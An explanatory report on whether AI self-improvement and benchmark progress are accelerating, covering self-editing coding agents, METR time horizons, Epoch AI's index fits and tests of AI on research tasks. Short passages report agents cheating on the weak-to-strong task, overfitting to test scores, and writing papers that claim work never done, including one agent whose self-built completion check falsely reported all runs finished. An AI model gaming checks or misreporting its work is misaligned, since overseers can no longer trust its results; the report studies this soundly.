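Researchers have since tried to improve the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well all their descendants perform, not just by the parents' own scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also changed the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. The agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own attempt at a task with another agent's. The table gives results for these systems and for Hyperagents, a system that can also edit its method of making improvements. Polyglot is a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages.

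| System | Benchmark | Starting score | Final score | New agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 80 |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 80 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 24 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% | 24 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 24 |
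| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 |

The last four rows start higher because those agents used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On SWE-bench, the Mendel version solved three more tasks than the Huxley version, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few repeat runs. Their Polyglot result is more impressive, but a score of 93% leaves little room to show whether the gains would have continued. The improvements also carried over to a set of harder software tasks, where the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7% with no further changes, compared with 16.7% for the original agent.

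These systems contain some feedback. When Zhang and colleagues had the original Darwin agent make all the edits, the gains tapered off quickly, which suggests the improved agents were better at improving themselves. The researchers left open whether a longer run would have kept producing gains.

The underlying model limits how much an agent can improve by editing its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes another self-editing agent, SICA, whose code gave it no advantage over the bare model on difficult mathematics and science questions. Better editing tools help an agent navigate a large program, but they do little for problems the model must solve by reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best Darwin agent, which had evolved with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score rose to 59.5%. People supplied that better model from outside the self-improvement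 loop. The researchers did not have the agent rewrite the training code to produce a better model, but left that for future work.

The Darwin system improves itself by changing its own code, so it also depends on a task that closely matches that skill. Getting better at poetry, for example, would not help it write better changes. Its instructions for proposing changes are fixed and specific to coding. Hyperagents makes those instructions editable and so can work in other fields. In 100 rounds, its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0% to 71%. Part of that gain was superficial, since the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

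The more important test measured how well the agents could produce improvements. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original agent produced little or no improvement on this task, while the evolved agents produced substantial improvement. The evolved agents had developed general methods, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance, that also worked in the new field. Even so, Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

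### Whether any published loop accelerates

Chen and colleagues call a loop bounded if it improves a system against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended if the system also changes the standard or the process that improves it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study bounded loops. In most, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the results and decide what to use. They describe loops with no human review as "sparse" but don't count them. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

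The survey's nearest example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, in which an AI system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human help. The result placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. During the run, the system detected that its internal test score was rising without a matching improvement on the outside measure, and it changed its search in response. This is an important step because a loop that can detect a failing check may avoid what happened to R-Zero. However, the run lasted only four rounds, and people had chosen the goal.

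*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that a highly autonomous process may still feed little back into AI development if its results fail evaluation or never reach the next system. Most of the agents described here improve their own code but not the model they run on. According to Schlak, no AI could create a complete, improved copy of itself as of July 2026.

None of these published loops shows self-sustaining acceleration. R-Zero improved and then got worse, R-Quest and Dr. Zero levelled off, and MM-Zero was still improving, but after only five rounds. The self-editing agents made large gains, but their underlying model stayed fixed and the gains came over a few dozen edits.

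Test scores are also a poor way to look for acceleration, since they can't rise above 100% and a loop that was speeding up might appear to level off. The *Hyperagents* transfer test suggests a better method. Researchers could take an agent from every tenth generation, give each one the same starting agent to improve and the same number of attempts, and compare the gains. If the loop were accelerating, the gains would grow by increasing amounts from one sampled generation to the next. So far the published comparison covers only original and evolved agents, which shows that the ability to improve can itself improve, but not that the improvement accelerates.

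## Whether benchmark progress has sped up

The loops in published experiments are small compared with what AI companies run internally. If AI is already speeding up its own development inside these companies, the models they release should be improving faster than before. Researchers look for this speedup mainly in METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capabilities index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

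In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon because benchmarks become too easy so quickly that no single one could compare GPT-2 with much later models. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as guessing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

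The researchers timed skilled people on more than 800 attempts at the tasks and defined each task's length as the average time of those who succeeded. Thirteen models then tried the same tasks, and a program scored their work. For each model, the researchers fitted the logistic curve described earlier to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. This gives the curve a slope of about 0.6 per doubling, instead of the 1.5 in the earlier example. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The researchers get the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line.

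### How Epoch AI fits a capabilities index

A time horizon requires somebody to time people on the tasks. An index works out how hard the questions are from the models' own results instead. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used a formula from educational testing called the two-parameter logistic model:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b))).

θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The second parameter of the question, a, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. If a is 2, that better model has an 88% chance.

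A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted successes match the real ones as closely as possible. The models don't all need scores on the same tests. If models A and B have scores on an easy test, and B and C have scores on a hard one, B's results link the two tests and put A and C on one scale.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. To make its mathematics index comparable with ECI, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point on the mathematics index is a twentieth of the gap between the two models. Lewis's objection to the y-axis therefore applies to any change in the slope of such an index, though fitting many tests together avoids each test's ceiling.

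### The doubling time since 2025

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. That August ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had thought much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by then, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. In early 2026 the newsletter Natural 20 quoted an estimate of 123 days, and in November Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported 3.6 months (about 110 days).

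| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt, first part of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Natural 20, early 2026 | 123 days | 7.8-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time in the table shrinks at every step, but this could reflect a single change of pace rather than self-sustaining acceleration, because the estimates cover different periods. If progress sped up once, in 2024, an estimate covering the years before and after would mix the two rates, and the estimated doubling time would fall as the older models counted for less. In early 2026, estimates that included only models released since 2024 were already around three months. The November figure is therefore good evidence that progress is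 much faster than it was before 2024, but weak evidence that it is still speeding up.

The difference is large either way. At a doubling time of seven months, a 50-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about six hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues instead found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated from their trend that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours, horizons would reach that length around September 2027 at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and by mid-2028 even at the old pace of seven months.

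The 27-hour figure, however, comes from a new set of tasks, many of them longer than any in the original suite, so comparing it with older measurements is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the earlier tasks in February 2026, and growth from 12 hours to 27 by November would imply a doubling time of about eight months. Progress may have slowed, but METR's fitted trend suggests the opposite, so a more likely explanation is that the new tasks are harder for models than old ones of the same nominal length.

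The same problem makes forecasts hard to score. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls a forecast of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 appeared soon afterwards, and the researcher concluded that 24 hours was too low, partly because the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The November reading was close to the original forecast but doesn't show what the same models would have scored on the original tasks.

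The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the earlier speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

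A model crossing this flat stretch would seem to improve sharply after only a modest gain in ability, which may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The flat stretch can't explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best model was already past it by then, at 50 minutes.

### Work that needs judgement

Time horizons cover tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Their update also included tasks that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers judged none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments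 and did worse than people.

METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If none of the designs was useful, the bar can't have been very high. Such grades also have no unit, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and two ratings a year apart could fit either a steady or an accelerating trend. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

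METR's tests of individual models fit the same pattern. In METR's June 2026 evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In its 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR saw a substantial improvement over the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

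If research taste is what holds AI research back, the ability that matters most for a critical threshold has the shortest and vaguest record.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is the most careful published attempt to distinguish an acceleration from a continuing trend. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

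| Curve | Score at time t | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Differs between reasoning and other models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
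| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, an exponential curve there would mean that the doubling time itself kept shrinking.

Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to early data and measuring how well it predicted later data. For the time horizon, the first fit used models up to January 2024. The researchers then added one data point at a time, refitting the curves each time and judging them mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in daily values between record-setting models, because otherwise a company that released models more often might seem to be progressing faster. To test the ranking,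 they left out single models or short stretches of data and checked whether a different curve came first.

Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. Overall, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump over the others and then improved about two to three times as fast.

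A single line fit the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning may therefore have sped up progress in the skills it targets and left the rest on their old trend. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to show a change in slope.

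The test doesn't show that reasoning was the cause. In the same few months, companies also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and any of these could explain the change. The reasoning split also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers chose it knowing when the new kind of model had arrived, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line.

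Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, because an accelerating curve can closely match an abrupt change in slope. Suppose an index rises by 6 points a year and then abruptly starts rising by 14, rates close to the ECI slopes for the two kinds of model. The hyperbola 92.8 + 154/(4.07 − t), where t is years since the change, gives nearly the same scores for a long time.

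| Years from the change | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 118 | 124 | 130 | 144 | 151 | 158 | 165 |
| Hyperbola | 118 | 123 | 131 | 143 | 153 | 167 | 191 |

For the first three and a half years, the curves stay within about two points of each other, and ordinary variation between models could easily hide a gap that small. One curve shows steady progress, while the other becomes infinite a little over four years after the change. If the change came with the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's data stopped around when the curves begin to separate. Some rounds of the test also included as few as four or five models to fit.

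Another year of data should rule this hyperbola in or out. It can't rule out every hyperbola, because one that reaches infinity in 2040 would stay close to the lines for much longer. Researchers can therefore set limits on how soon such a curve could reach infinity, but they can't show from scores alone that progress will remain steady.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Judgments about whether progress has sped up can depend heavily on a few data points, as an argument over a single model in spring 2026 shows. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on AECI, the company's internal version of the index. Opus 4.6 was two months old, and a gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

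Anthropic calculated how much the slope had changed, but the result depended on where it placed the start of the new trend. With a break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, and with a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The steeper figure depended mostly on one model, Mythos Preview, so it was hardly evidence of a lasting trend.

There were at least three possible explanations. Mythos Preview might have been a one-off jump, the start of a faster trend, or the result of training a larger model with more computing power. Leaked information suggested it belonged to a new class of models bigger than Opus, while Anthropic credited human research but gave few details. More computing power could produce either a one-off jump or a lasting faster trend, depending on whether Anthropic kept adding it at the faster rate.

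Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the trend line through the earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above it, was about five months ahead. This suggested that the jump came from the larger model and had not improved the rest of the range. It provided little evidence about feedback, because Mythos Preview came too late to have contributed much to Opus 4.7.

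If Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump, later models of the same class should stay about as far above the old trend line as it was. In June METR judged Mythos 5 a "roughly on-trend" advance, though it could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. In November, with more models to compare, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's scores in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well, while a jump alone did not. That slope is within the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic's overall pace, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives as 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

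So the people who suspected a jump and those who suspected a faster trend may both have been right. Epoch AI had found both when reasoning models arrived. But a good fit to past data doesn't establish what caused the change.

OpenAI's models have prompted a similar argument. METR reported in late November that the company's pretraining loss had begun to improve faster around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Spud, the model it finished that March, combined two years of research, and the company could then quickly use computing power that it had not been exploiting. On this account, the acceleration came mostly from catching up and should fade once OpenAI has done so. gw does not claim to know that this is true but considers it the default explanation. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing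 power would test it by removing the effect of catching up.

### How far to trust the measurements

Long tasks are scarce. The 2025 suite had 14 that took people eight hours or more, and METR's Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) raised that to 31 out of 228. Even then, Natural 20 reported a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval reaching 98 hours, far longer than most of the available tasks. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member.

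The longer tasks in the November update will help only briefly. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of expert work. At the current pace, models would go from a 27-hour horizon to a 32-hour horizon within a month.

The wide intervals matter less for the trend than for any one model. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed in either case.

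A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But METR's original tasks had clear instructions, needed little background knowledge and had to be suitable for automatic scoring. Naam argues that this selects for clear-cut problems and leaves out the messier ones found in ordinary work.

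Kwa and colleagues had tried to answer this by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the slope, though a program could score even the messier tasks.

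Results from actual workplaces are less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal data implies that OpenAI's models had a time horizon of only about 12 minutes at an 80% success rate.

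Some of that gap may come from differences in who was timed to measure task length. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's figures are based on the times of its own experienced staff, that difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap Naam found to about twofold to sevenfold. It would not explain why OpenAI's internal horizon grew so slowly between June and October.

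Public models also lag behind those that companies use internally. If the lag stays the same, the public trend shows the correct rate of progress, only later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a three-month lag means that the best internal model has a horizon about 1.8 times as long as that of the best public one. But if companies start to hold back their strongest models for longer, progress will look slower than it is, and an acceleration could be well under way before it appears on any outside benchmark.

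## Tests of AI on AI research tasks

Time horizons and capabilities indices cover many kinds of work, but the feedback loop depends on how well AI can do AI research, which researchers have begun to test directly. A research project has roughly five steps: choosing a problem, proposing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the result. Models now match or beat experts at the middle steps if someone else has set a clear goal. They are weakest at choosing the problem and interpreting the result.

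### Writing and running code

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

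The 52-fold speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, as Anthropic acknowledges, so it doesn't mean that the company can train its own models 52 times as fast. Comparing models is more informative because they all start from the same program, and the speed-up they achieve grew about 17-fold in 11 months. The comparison with people is less complete because Anthropic gives no figure for what a researcher could achieve with more time.

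### Designing experiments

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, tests this step separately from coding. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight open-ended tasks are in areas such as selecting pretraining data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, over at most five days.

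Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the best expert took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

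Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. This is good evidence that a model can beat experts at this step, but there were only about three experts per task, and the best attempt from a larger group would probably have been better.

The multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The multiplier can grow faster than quality because progress on a task usually slows down, so a modestly better model can reach the same result much sooner. Suppose an expert's score starts at zero after one hour and then rises with the logarithm of time. A model that scores 20% higher at every moment will match the expert's 40-hour result in about 22 hours, a multiplier of nearly 2. Despite the slower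 growth in quality, the rising multiplier could matter a great deal if experiments limit the pace of research, since a multiplier of 2 has much the same effect as chips that run twice as fast.

Frontier research rarely has a clear score to optimize, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried these harder versions, so the figures may understate how well the models compare with people. But the two models' multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so the results give no reason to think that progress is slower on messier tasks.

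Another model sorted 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, and a few altered a method's structure. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were altered methods. None of the sorted submissions from either group contained a newly invented component, perhaps because a project of this size rarely requires one, so the test can't show whether people are better than AI at inventing things.

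### When people set only the goal

An Anthropic project from April 2026 gave agents more freedom. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. They measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

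The best possible score is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days, or 800 hours in total, inventing and testing their own methods. They recovered 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

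The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see how each one scored on the test data, so part of their gain may have come from fitting that test. Some agents also cheated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. The researchers disqualified such entries.

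The methods transferred only partly. The best one, developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second-best helped with mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The method relies on the strong model already being able to tell, to some degree, which of two answers is better, but that signal was too faint on the production data. The researchers suspect that their way of asking the model was too simple. They tried only one method, so this is weak evidence against automated research in general. But the loop works only if discoveries made on small models improve large ones, and the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

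Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas could make up for a lack of research taste. That seems plausible when each trial is quick to run and can be scored immediately. In this project, a training run took less than two hours. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a later project in which similar agents worked on ten problems, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods significantly reduced the problems and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Trying many ideas is much less practical when one trial takes months of computing or when researchers can't agree on how to score the results.

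### Interpreting results

Models are less good at interpreting results. In the *TasteVal* records, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

*SciPredict* (2026) points to a similar weakness in the natural sciences. Some models predicted the outcomes of experiments more accurately than experts did, but the experts knew much better when to trust their own predictions. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable.

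Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in research. It picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It gave various models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

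Anthropic had chosen moments when the researchers went wrong, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% and 20%, a model would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both figures come from the same moments. Even so, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge was also a Claude model.

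### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. The researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time. Most models were near chance, including some of the strongest on other benchmarks.

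Researchers who judged proposals independently agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held opinions. It reached that 77% when the two proposals also had to differ by at least two points out of five. In a discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models had no chance to discuss and revise their judgements, and the researchers confirmed this. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

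*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with 2026 papers in the same fields. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely included the concrete approaches that human researchers pursued. Matching human choices is an imperfect standard, since a model might have better ideas, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart. The models seem better at identifying the right research area than at finding a promising approach within it. METR found much the same when it asked models to design new tests of AI.

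### Whole projects

The hardest tests combine all of these steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results as conference submissions. One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, before the right answers are known. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments.

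The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, so engineering problems do not explain the low scores. Of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas.

They then abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside the table model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with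 more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, repeated most of these failures on the second question.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews and most of the records so that others can check their interpretation.

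Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested newer models on 15 open problems, mostly in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing rather than AI. The scientists who proposed the problems listed the requirements for a successful paper. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code, its numbers contradicted the records, or it reported work the agent had never done. The table shows results for five of the agents.

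| Model | Integrity items passed | Scientists' items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Papers passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

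The last column hides the improvement in the others, as exact-match scoring does. If a paper had to pass 40 independent items, raising a model's pass rate on each from 84% to 99% would raise its chance of passing them all from about 0.1% to 67%. A few more steady gains could therefore make it look as if a model had suddenly become able to do a scientist's work. The scores may be somewhat inaccurate because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models being tested.

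The remaining errors may not be independent, though. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in judging its own work. In one, Fable 5 left four planned runs out of its launch script. It then built its completion check from the same script, so the check missed the omission and reported that all 41 runs were complete. A model that judged its own work more strictly might improve on many items at once.

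### A missing part or another skill

If research taste is a missing part, AI could improve at everything else for years with little effect on the pace of research, until a model with good taste arrived. *TastyBench* describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from each one. It cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which argues that unless AI gets better at selecting experiments, hardware and waiting time will soon limit the gains from faster coding. Anthropic allows that more data and computing power might not produce such judgement, which might instead require a new kind of model.

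But Anthropic also questions how much the loop depends on taste. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did nearly all of that work, people could spend their time choosing research directions, and research would speed up even if models never learned to choose them well.

The parts of taste that researchers have measured over time seem to be improving gradually. The *TasteVal* multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Opus 5.5, with many models in between, although the rise became steeper in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' error has fallen fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, closing about half of the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by chance. On the current trend, they would close 90%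 of it by October 2030.

Models also seem able to learn parts of research taste from experience. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark before anyone ran the experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 past experiments and found that giving a model knowledge from such experiments could improve its ranking of new ones more than switching models did. AI companies generate records of experiments every day, so they may be able to improve their models' judgement of research ideas without a new kind of model.

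There is no comparable record of how well AI chooses research problems. *TASTE* has a margin of error of ten points, which is too large to distinguish a slow rise from no rise, and the Kirgis study includes only two papers, too few to show a trend. The evidence so far suggests that AI is getting better at designing experiments and predicting their results, but it doesn't settle whether AI is getting better at choosing problems.

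A smooth rise in taste could still take AI past the critical point. Since December 2025, the *TasteVal* multiplier has grown by about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop needs research effort to grow by roughly that much, though the multiplier applies only to research spending on experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the economists' model, the loop sustained itself in a fully automated lab across most of the range of assumptions that the economists consider plausible. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as in small tasks on one chip.

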